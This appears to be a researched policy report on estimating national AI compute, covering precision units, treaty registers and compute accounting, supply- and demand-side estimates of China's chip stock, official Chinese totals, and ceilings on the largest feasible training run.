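# What rivals can infer about national AI capability from aggregate compute totals

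## What a national compute total is and why states would report it

A national compute total measures either the computing power, or "compute", that a country can use for artificial intelligence or the amount of computation it has spent on training AI systems over some period. Several researchers who draft international agreements on AI propose that states report the information needed to calculate such a total, and China's government already publishes one without any agreement. Compute attracts this attention because outsiders can count it more easily than anything else in AI development, including good ideas and good engineers. Chips are expensive physical objects made by a handful of companies, and a few hundred thousand of them in one place use as much electricity as a small city.

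A state that declares its compute total also informs rival governments, whose intelligence services compare the number with satellite photographs, trade records, intercepted messages and informants' reports. These rivals want to know how capable the state's best models are or soon could be (frontier capability), how quickly better ones will follow (development timelines), and how much of the effort serves the armed forces, and for what (military priorities). A total can at most narrow the range of plausible answers, and how far it does so depends first on what it measures.

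### Chips, training runs and units

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. A training run produces an AI model. The chips repeatedly pass examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust its parameters, the billions or trillions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The same chips can then run the finished model for users, which is called inference.

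Engineers measure computing work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The difference is like that between kilometres and kilometres per hour, but the two are often confused in writing on AI because "FLOPs" can mean either. Chip speeds are usually compared with that of the H100, which Nvidia, the dominant American supplier, began selling in 2022. Its peak speed is 989 TFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations per second, on 16-bit numbers.

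Precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number, greatly affects its speed. FP32, FP16 and FP8 use 32, 16 and 8 bits, and shorter numbers are coarser but quicker to process. *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article on chip policy, cites Nvidia's rule of thumb that speed roughly doubles each time the length halves. At FP8 the same H100 reaches 1,979 TFLOP/s.

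Suppose a government declares 100 EFLOPS, or 10^20 FLOP per second, without giving the precision. If officials counted at FP16, where an H100 performs 989 trillion FLOP per second, the total equals about 101,000 H100s. If they counted at FP8, where an H100 performs 1,979 trillion, it equals about 50,500. If they counted at FP32, where the rule of thumb gives roughly 495 trillion, it equals about 202,000. The same honest declaration could therefore describe countries whose hardware differs by up to a factor of four.

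To avoid this, analysts convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed, but they base the conversion on different number formats. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines the unit by FP16 speed. It is a draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware, uses FP8. The choice makes no difference for the H100, because its speed times bits is nearly the same either way (989 × 16 is 15,824 and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832), but it does for chips that speed up more or less than the H100 as numbers get shorter. Nvidia's newer Blackwell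 chips can also compute with four-bit numbers, which doubles their speed again, and an eight-bit comparison leaves that out.

Specialists also differ on how to count a chip's performance. ChinaTalk credits one Blackwell chip, the B200, with about 10,000 TFLOP/s at FP8. Epoch AI counts each Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems as 2.53 H100e, or about 5,000 TFLOP/s. The twofold gap probably arises because Nvidia also quotes a "sparse" peak, which assumes that the chip can skip multiplications by zero. If a treaty didn't specify which convention to use, a state could halve or double its reported total without lying.

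Even a properly converted total gives little information about quality. ChinaTalk imagines two countries with 2 million H100e each. "Nvidiana" has about 1.55 million chips, about 300,000 of them the newest kind, packed into a few data centres. "Huaweiopolis" needs about 7 million chips to reach the same total, mostly older or weaker, with only 50,000 of the newest. Its chips take longer to get data from their own memory, and because each does less, more of them must exchange results over slower links. ChinaTalk concludes that Huaweiopolis cannot train the next generation of frontier models (the most capable of their time) and that adding chips would not help. Huaweiopolis would be at a disadvantage, but a thought experiment is not enough to show that it could not train them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 of its Ascend chips, beats Nvidia's comparable NVL72 on a single-server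 benchmark, though it needs more than five times as many chips to do so. Using many weak chips costs more and wastes more, but how much more depends on the engineering.

### Capacity and usage, declared and estimated

A capacity total is the combined peak speed of all the AI chips a country has on a given date, in FLOP/s or H100e. A usage total is the number of FLOP the country used for AI training over a period. To calculate usage from capacity, one needs the length of the period, the share of the chips used for training, and their utilisation, meaning the fraction of peak speed they reach in practice.

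Scher and colleagues consider 16 H100s running at FP8 and assume half of peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Together the chips perform 16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5, or about 1.6 × 10^16, operations a second. They would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the figure they use, so a single H100 would have needed about 96 years to train it. Serious training therefore takes thousands of chips, which is why a rival cares how many a state has.

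The same capacity can be used in very different ways. A country could spend most of its chip time serving models to customers and train very little, or do the reverse for six months. A capacity total therefore gives an upper limit on training, while a usage total shows what a country did but not what it could do next.

A national total also depends on whose compute is counted. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, own almost none of the chips they use and rent them from cloud companies. When companies rent across borders, the number of chips on a country's soil, the number its companies own and the number its companies use can all differ. If a Chinese developer rents servers in the United States, their chips count toward the total used by Chinese companies and the total on American soil.

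A state can declare its own compute total, or outsiders can estimate it. An estimate is uncertain because outsiders lack information, and a careful one includes an error range. A declared total is one exact number, but it can be flawed because of the definitions behind it, sloppy counting or deliberate falsehood.

Outsiders still have to estimate compute after a declaration when the declarer picks the unit that suits it. OpenAI disclosed its capacity for the end of 2025 as 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power. To convert that into chips, Epoch AI had to guess whether the figure covered only the computers or also the cooling, and which generations of chip OpenAI had installed. It estimated 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

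### Why an agreement would ask for totals

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most concrete proposal, though it would require a register rather than a total. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each country would have to list every cluster above 16 H100e, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. The list would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Countries would update it at least every 90 days. Anyone with the register could add up the entries to get a national capacity total that omits only smaller clusters. The register would go to a technical body under a council whose first members are the United States and China, so each would in effect be reporting to its main rival, in far more detail than a total contains.

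Such lists have precedents, including the inventories of capital ships and tonnage that signatories of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty exchanged. One use is to let inspectors compare the chips a country lists with the chips that manufacturers and server companies sold into it over the previous few years. If the sales records show many more chips than the list does, someone has to explain where the others went. The easiest excuse would be that they broke, but the draft counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

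Comparing declared totals with sales is probably quite a good check on chips that passed through ordinary sales channels, because so few firms make them. It works less well for smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have likely brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and with that much uncertainty an inspector cannot tell whether a register omits several hundred thousand chips. Yet by the same arithmetic as before, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. The comparison can expose a large or careless fraud, but it could not by itself rule out a hidden cluster big enough to break the treaty, which is why the draft adds inspections, satellite surveillance and protection for whistleblowers.

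The other use is to enforce caps. The same draft would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Satellites cannot measure FLOP, so inspectors would need another way to check that a known data centre had not secretly exceeded the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one such method, called compute accounting. A data centre logs what its chips did, and inspectors check parts of the log, for instance by re-running some of the jobs. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run.

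In a hypothetical case, a thousand H100s running for 30 days at FP8 and half of peak speed would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If inspectors could verify 95% of that, the other 5% would be about 1.3 × 10^23, well below the ban threshold but more than ten times the monitoring threshold. After eight months at this rate, the unverified part would pass 10^24. Even a small percentage of a large total can be enough compute for a large run, which may be why Scher and Thiergart concede that the argument from leftover chip-hours is "non-trivial" for most ways of checking.

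*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, divides the problem in a similar way. Inspectors would check that the declared uses of large collections of chips comply with the rules, and separately that no undeclared uses exist. Declared uses are self-reported, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. To rule out undeclared uses, inspectors would account for the use of every known data centre and make sure that no one has hidden others. One of the proposed methods explicitly needs a usage total. Power meters and similar sensors in a data centre give an expected amount of computation, and the declared jobs have to add up to it. The paper acknowledges that much of the technology does not exist yet or lacks serious testing.

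*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and five include reporting of compute use. The proposals by Baker and colleagues and by MIRI contain both. The count overstates the consensus somewhat, since two of the eight come from MIRI and the writers borrow from one another. Still, the comparison shows that people who try to design a verifiable agreement often include declarations of chips and, somewhat less often, declarations of use, which may well be more sensitive.

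Governments do not appear to have agreed to report compute totals yet. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Plans reported before the November summit in Shenzhen covered model testing, an incident channel and human control (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). No report found up to late November mentions compute reporting, but the public record may be incomplete, because at least one understanding from the summit was never put in a written statement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

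### A cap without an agreement

A state can also use a compute total against a rival without the rival's cooperation. In August 2025, John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, proposed in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the US hold China's aggregate computing power to 10% of its own (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). The total would include the chips China makes and the chips it buys. The Commerce Department would assess each export licence by how much it added to that total, and would permit only chips slightly better than the best China could mass-produce. Some accounts, including ChinaTalk's, date the proposal to December. In another committee letter to Lutnick on 12 December, Moolenaar objected to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip and called aggregate compute the "single most decisive factor" in advanced AI development,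 but he did not repeat the cap.

China would have declared nothing under this plan. American intelligence agencies would have estimated its total each year, with medium or high confidence. The plan also lacked a unit, since Moolenaar left the "metric definitions" for later. As evidence of the gap, he compared the Commerce Department's projection that Huawei would make at most 200,000 chips in 2025 with the roughly 14 million that American companies were deploying. The ratio is 1.4%, but it compares one firm's yearly output with a year's installation of many kinds of chips, and it leaves out the chips China already had. Under a strict 10% limit, the legality of a shipment could depend on whether the total counted chips or speed, or on whether speed was measured in FP8 or FP16.

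Moolenaar later moved away from capping the total. According to ChinaTalk, his SCALE Act instead limits each exported chip to 110% of the performance of the best chip that China can make at scale. ChinaTalk prefers this version because American officials can observe a chip's performance more easily than a nation's stock of chips. But it gives up the cap's purpose, since a limit on each chip does not stop a buyer from ordering more of them.

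## How outsiders estimate a country's compute without its help

Moolenaar's cap would have required American agencies to estimate China's total compute every year without China's help. Researchers outside government have tried this with public information. They can count the chips a country has obtained (the supply-side method), or add up the work its AI industry does and calculate how many chips that work needs (the demand-side method). In April 2026, ChinaTalk published one estimate of each kind for China, by two writers who did not share their numbers until both had finished. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, or 14% of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates for the whole world.

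### Counting the chips

Aqib Zakaria made the supply-side estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* He split China's supply into four channels and gave each a median estimate and a 90% confidence range.

| Channel | Median (H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Revenue that Nvidia and AMD report |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | Indictments, press reports, black-market listings |
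| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports, Epoch AI's data on Huawei |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Tenders and reports on single data centres |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

Legal imports are the easiest to count, because American export controls led Nvidia to design chips for Chinese customers. Nearly all of these chips went to China, so an analyst can estimate how many it imported by dividing Nvidia's reported revenue from a chip by its price. The H20, which Nvidia sold there until April 2025, is the largest case. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on chip smuggling, puts Chinese purchases of the H20 at almost $18 billion. Zakaria counts about 1.5 million of them, which implies a price of about $12,000 each. An H20 has only about 15% of an H100's peak speed, so 1.5 million of them equal 224,000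 H100e. That figure is fair for training but understates their usefulness for inference, because the H20 moves data to and from its memory very quickly. Zakaria thinks it arguably serves users better than an H100 does.

The A100, which Chinese companies could buy freely until October 2022, is harder to count because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip owners assumes that Chinese customers took between 10% and 20% of all A100s. Zakaria uses about 198,000 chips, or 62,000 H100e, so even a large error would hardly change a total of 2.8 million.

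Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the domestic chips, with about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B and 650,000 of the newer 910C. Nine smaller makers add the equivalent of some 200,000 H100s. The largest, Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but they are slow and together match only 70,500 H100s. Company reports give a reasonable idea of how many chips these firms have shipped, but it is less certain how many H100s each chip should count for and whether the chips reach their advertised speed in use.

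Zakaria calls the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad "the mother of all uncertainties". He multiplied the known or reported size of data centres that serve these companies, most of them in Southeast Asia, by a factor to account for undiscovered arrangements. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. He also asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would tell him.

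This channel is the largest of the four, so it matters whether the chips are useful for training. Zakaria at ChinaTalk thinks the distance to China causes too much delay for large training runs. A reader who objected in the comments seems to be right. During training the chips exchange data inside one building, so it makes little difference whether the engineers are in Johor or Beijing. The reader suggests that Chinese rules against sending user data abroad are the greater obstacle.

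Zakaria's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million comes from adding the four low ends and then the four high ends, which is right only if all four guesses are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the usual rule for combining them gives very roughly 2.2 to 4 million. But he may have made the separate ranges too narrow, particularly for rented chips. He claims only that his number is correct to within an order of magnitude, and he does not subtract chips that have broken down.

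### Smuggled chips

Smugglers don't publish accounts, so each estimate of smuggled chips scales up from known cases. Zakaria's figure of 140,000 chips for 2024 comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank. Its researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers call these data patchy and likely unreliable. Their 90% range for the year runs from about 17,500 to 780,000 chips, a factor of 45. Zakaria counted each chip as one H100e, but about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were older A100s. After correcting for this, Epoch AI puts the CNAS estimate at 103,000 H100e.

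For 2025 he ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many thousands of times, drawing each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, to produce a spread of estimates. The median was 312,000 H100e, up 30% from 240,000 because American prosecutors had indicted employees of Supermicro, a server maker, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to China.

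Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is higher, at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers estimated the total in two ways, from diversion (chips that disappear on the way to legitimate buyers) and from resale (chips on sale in China).

To estimate how many chips were diverted, Epoch AI's researchers added up the public allegations, which total about 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nine tenths of this. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that appears to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. The researchers discounted the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. They guess that between 10% and 80% of smuggling has come to light, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion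 and corporate fraud. The observed cases would need multiplying by 1.25 if the true rate is 80%, and by ten if it is 10%. Epoch AI concedes that it cannot tell from the available evidence which is right.

The resale estimate multiplied the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each vendor sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then added a little for chips that bypass the vendors. Its median was 700,000, compared with 530,000 for diversion. Averaging the two estimates produced a narrower range than either had alone, but some of that narrowing is artificial because the estimates share several cases.

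The three published estimates are only partly independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the same CNAS work. If CNAS misjudged the number of vendors or the size of their sales, the other two estimates are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

Customs records offer a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't depend on vendors or indictments. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a comparison of how Malaysia and China recorded the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A smuggler has much more reason to lie to Malaysian customs than to Chinese customs, because selling these chips is legal inside China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of the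 gap may be innocent, since importers usually record where goods were made and exporters record where they sent them. A Malaysian server shipped through Singapore can therefore appear in China's records as an import from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's as an export to China. Some of the missing servers may also be Supermicro's or Megaspeed's, which are already in Epoch AI's list. Still, the gap makes the lowest estimates of smuggling harder to believe.

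Tracing individual shipments uncovers far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap.

If Epoch AI's median replaced Zakaria's in the supply-side count, China's total would rise from 2.8 million to about 3.1 million. The top of Epoch AI's range would bring it to 4 million.

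### Working back from the workloads

The demand-side estimate avoids the smuggling problem because a chip does the same work however it reached the country. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino added up the Chinese AI workloads he could identify, from chatbots to video generation, and estimated that inference needs about 237,000 H100e running continuously.

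The largest item, at 50,000 H100e, is businesses that send requests to AI models through their own software. OpenAI disclosed that about 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens a year (tokens are the fragments of words that a model processes), and that about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. That is at least 290 trillion tokens. Corvino assumes that an H100 processes 0.8 million tokens an hour, so the work would keep 41,000 of them busy all year. He then added OpenAI's competitors according to what he calls a "vibe" of their success, and put China at 40% of the American level. He says the answer could be anywhere from 20,000 to 70,000. He is least confident about his 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial systems. Casual users add little, since 300 million people who each ask a few short questions a day need only about 1,000 H100e.

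To estimate training compute, he started with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3 and raised the figure by half because he suspects Chinese labs of understating their compute. He then assumed how many runs, failed runs and experiments five large labs, ten medium-sized ones and five with state or military links would carry out. This gave 298 million H100e-hours a year, about 70 times the adjusted figure for DeepSeek-V3. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% of capacity, each chip supplies 2,336 hours a year, so the country needs about 128,000 H100e for training.

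Getting from chips at work to chips owned takes two more steps. Inference chips are sometimes idle because demand falls at night and companies keep some in reserve, so Corvino divided the 237,000 by a utilisation of 55% and got 431,000. Adding the training chips gives about 558,000 H100e, which he regards as the fewest China could have. He then divided this by 20%, his guess at the share of China's purchased chips operating at a given moment, to allow for chips in transit, in storage or in half-finished data centres. That gives 2.8 million H100e.

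The total depends almost entirely on the 20% figure. Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. Moving from 20% to 21% lowers the total by 130,000 H100e, more than twice what he estimates for all Chinese business use. He bases the percentage mainly on conversations with people in the industry and the range that others commonly propose. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from a research institute under China's industry ministry, supports the general idea that many chips are idle. It reports that the load on AI computing centres varies widely, especially at those that local governments and state companies built, but this is consistent with both 10% and 30%.

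Corvino also seems to count idle chips twice in the last step. In his model, 237,000 chips are running inference at any given moment and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 are running training. If these 271,000 chips are 20% of the fleet, the fleet is 1.4 million. But he divides 558,000 by 20%, and the 558,000 already includes idle chips. The resulting fleet of 2.8 million would imply a utilisation just under 10%, slightly below the bottom of his own range. China's utilisation may be that low, but he meant to assume 20%.

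The agreement between the two ChinaTalk estimates is weak evidence, because both ranges are so wide that two sensible guesses had a fair chance of being close. Corvino would have reported 3.7 million if he had assumed 15% instead of 20%, and 2.2 million if he had assumed 25%. Either number would have been as well supported as the one he published. He says the two writers may be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. His method is more useful for setting a lower bound. If his list of workloads is roughly right, China could hardly have fewer than about half a million H100e.

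### China's official total

Chinese officials publish the country's "intelligent computing power", a capacity total for AI computing. In January 2026 a vice minister of industry announced that it had reached 1,590 EFLOPS in 2025 but did not specify the precision (China Daily, 2026), so the total could have meant anything from about 0.8 million H100e (at FP8) to 3.2 million (at FP32). The National Data Administration repeated the number in a June report and specified FP16 (Gao, 2026, *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*). The official total for the end of 2025 is therefore about 1.6 million H100e.

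Zakaria's three domestic channels (legal imports, smuggled chips and Chinese-made chips) add up to about 1.8 million, 13% above the official number. This is a better test than the comparison with Corvino because Zakaria does not use the official total, which came up only when a reader asked about it in the comments. Both numbers also roughly measure the chips inside China, whereas the 2.8 million includes chips abroad that a count of Chinese facilities would presumably miss.

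But a match to within 13% can hide errors that offset each other. Zakaria's count is 1.82 million with smuggled chips and 1.37 million without them. The official 1.6 million is almost exactly halfway between, so it doesn't show whether Chinese officials include smuggled chips. Owners have little reason to hide these chips from their own government, but the government might leave them out to keep Washington from learning the extent of the smuggling. The total might also omit military computing centres, servers on companies' own premises, and chips bought but not yet installed. Or it could include hardware that Zakaria leaves out, such as chips from the smallest Chinese makers.

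Knowing how officials gather the data could settle some of this, but they have said little about it in public. In *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), an English account of the June report, China's trade-promotion council (CCPIT) mentions a national platform that monitors 1,129 computing facilities and can allocate 110,000 PFLOPS of their capacity to users, or 7% of the national total. Officials may count the rest by monitoring equipment they cannot allocate, or from forms that operators fill in.

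Precision caused more trouble in earlier years, when Chinese totals used FP32. Comparing one of those totals with a new one shows a doubling that never happened. Even a recent figure could mislead if its precision was missing. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025) gave 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 without stating the precision. A year later, Xinhua (2026) reported 2,185 EFLOPS at FP16 for the end of June 2026, a rise of 177%. Dividing 2,185 by 2.77 gives 789, which nearly matches the 2025 figure, so that figure must be FP16 too.

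In late August, the director of the National Institute of Data Development, which is linked to the data agency, gave a second official number for June 2026. He put capacity at the end of the month at 2.4 million PFLOPS, or 2,400 EFLOPS. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported this as 50.9% above the end of 2025, which is correct if he started from the same 1,590 EFLOPS as the industry ministry. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the ministry's figure for the end of March. That figure fits a steady rise to the ministry's June number of 2,185, so the June number doesn't look like a mistake. The 10% gap between the two June numbers is too small to come from a difference in precision, which would produce a factor of about two. More likely, the two bodies count different facilities, or one includes capacity that is built but not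 yet running.

The ten percent difference is 215 EFLOPS, or about 217,000 H100e, nearly as much compute as all the H20s that China bought from Nvidia. Two parts of the same government can apparently disagree by that much without intending to deceive anyone, so an inspector who found a gap of that size between a declaration and an independent count couldn't take it as proof of cheating.

Outside estimates are also poor at exposing deliberate lies. The low estimates for Zakaria's three domestic channels add up to 1.15 million H100e, and the high estimates to 3 million. If China had 2.5 million and declared 1.6 million, public evidence could not show that the declaration was false.

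### Counting American compute

The United States publishes no national total, but outsiders can estimate one from what companies report to investors, because a few listed companies own most of the country's AI chips and buy them from other listed companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 to five American firms: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Together they hold about 14 million H100 equivalents, including about 5 million at Google.

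Epoch AI estimates chip sales from revenue because manufacturers mostly do not disclose how many chips they sell, as the *Methodology* for its chip-sales data explains. Nvidia tells investors that roughly half its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, and financial analysts divide that half among individual firms (Microsoft's share is about 21%). Epoch AI then checks the result against each firm's capital spending and adds 3% to 6% to the chip counts because big customers pay lower prices.

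These estimates can be precise for a company that discloses its power capacity, such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. CoreWeave told the stock-market regulator that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of computing equipment at the end of 2024. Comparing these figures with the previous year's gives 1,472 watts per H100, including its share of the servers and network. For 2025 CoreWeave disclosed only its power, 850 megawatts by the end of the year, which Epoch AI converted into about 781,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 758,000 to 805,000. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that this many chips should earn $4.9 billion at market rents, and CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. The range for CoreWeave is 3% either way, while the top of the range for chips smuggled into China is more than five times the bottom.

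Most of the American estimates are less precise than this one. The range for Google's own chips runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, and about a quarter of all Nvidia compute belongs to owners whom Epoch AI does not list separately, some of them outside the United States. The total also depends on whether it counts chips located in the United States or chips owned by Americans, since American companies often build data centres abroad, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes.

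The same ambiguity explains most of the disagreement over China's share of world compute. Ownership data, which exclude smuggled and rented chips, put it at just over 5%. Epoch AI reports that a count from customs records, which tracks where chips physically end up, gives about 10% for China and 72% for the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found 15% for China and about three quarters for the United States, but it counted only known large clusters. ChinaTalk's 14% includes all the compute that Chinese companies can access.

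Satellite images and power data can help analysts estimate the compute at individual sites. An image can show a data centre's size and how much cooling and electrical equipment stands beside it, which limits the power it can draw, and an analyst can convert power into chips. A megawatt runs about 680 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's later B200 chips to equal about 1,200 H100s, so an analyst who does not know the chip generation can be wrong by nearly a factor of two. The method suits very large sites, such as Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, whose capacity Epoch AI puts at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's giant site in Tennessee. It is much less helpful for a national total. The National Data Administration counted 42 Chinese clusters of at least 10,000 chips at the end of 2025, and a good part of the country's capacity may well be in smaller centres that look like any other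 office or warehouse.

If both governments declared their totals, China would learn less than the United States would. Chinese analysts can already follow American purchases almost as they happen. By early November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, it was public that Broadcom, which makes chips with Google, had shipped about 2 million H100e in the third quarter. That one product line exceeded China's entire official total for the end of 2025 in three months. An American declaration would add the location of chips that American firms own and whatever the government keeps in classified facilities. A Chinese declaration, if it were true and clearly defined its terms, could replace a range of 1.15 to 3 million with a single number. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) faced the same imbalance when they charted the world's AI clusters. They labelled the Chinese data a lower bound and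 left China out of the chart of planned clusters because they knew too little about its projects.

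## From a national total to the largest possible training run

A rival that knows a country's capacity total can calculate an upper limit on the training runs that country could carry out. The formula is short:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s of each chip × utilisation × seconds of training

The European Commission (2025) gives AI developers the same formula in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. In one example, the developer of a language model reported 370,000 hours of H100 time. At 989 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

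The formula also works for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower data transfer. At 35% utilisation this gives 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 that the MIRI draft treaty uses.

### The ceiling

ChinaTalk counted roughly 1.8 million H100e inside China. At FP16, these chips have a combined peak speed of 1.78 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If they run at 35% of peak, they deliver 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and the formula gives a total of 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP over 90 days (7.8 million seconds). China could reach this ceiling only if every AI chip in the country spent all 90 days training one model. The run would use about 1,600 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's.

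Utilisation is another source of error, besides the number of chips. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of AI models, puts typical utilisation at 30% to 50%. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed only 15% to 35% for Chinese companies that train on H800s. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts at a task, they assumed 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The more of its training a lab does by reinforcement learning, the further the run falls below the ceiling.

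Developers can partly choose how long a training run lasts. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. A government in a race might accept that inefficiency, and training for nine months instead of three would raise the ceiling to 1.5 × 10^28.

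If a rival thinks China has between 1.15 and 3 million H100e, that utilisation is between 15% and 50%, and that the run lasts three to nine months, it would estimate the largest possible run at between 1.3 × 10^27 and 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP, a 26-fold range. An exact declaration of the number of chips would narrow that range by a factor of 2.6, to tenfold.

Running the same chips at FP8 could raise the ceiling by another factor of two, to 10^28 operations. The European Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

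Published ceilings also use different assumptions. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, wrote that Huawei's Ascend chips could in theory perform 10^28 FLOP a year together. That is twice the ceiling for the whole country, apparently because it assumes the chips run at peak speed all year. Running them for 90 days at 35% of peak speed would reduce the total to about 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

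### From the ceiling to a likely run

In practice, several labs share a country's chips, and each lab uses its chips to serve customers and run many experiments besides the main training run. The table applies an illustrative share for each of these factors to the 1.8 million H100e.

| What the chips are for | Share kept | H100e left | FLOP in 90 days | How a rival could estimate the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
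| Everything in the country | 100% | 1,800,000 | 4.8 × 10^27 | |
| The leading lab | 10% | 180,000 | 4.8 × 10^26 | Power disclosures, cloud spending, known data centres |
| Its research and training | 50% | 90,000 | 2.4 × 10^26 | Company accounts, revenue, number of users |
| One training run | 25% | 22,500 | 6 × 10^25 | Reported chip-hours, stock-market filings, largest cluster |

The training run in the last row is 80 times smaller than the ceiling, but still about 20 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's. How far a rival can trust this estimate depends on the three shares.

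The best evidence on the leading lab's share is American. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI) probably used under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The median estimates for these labs in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to 6.1 million H100e. If chips took three months to go from sale to use, 16 million H100e were probably running at the time, and the five labs used 38% of them. If chips took six months, about 12 million were running and the labs used half.

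OpenAI, the largest of the five labs, had about 1.7 million H100e, which Epoch AI inferred from OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts. That is 10% to 15% of the chips running worldwide and about 12% of the 14 million H100e that the five big American technology companies own, so 10% is a reasonable guess for the leading American lab's share.

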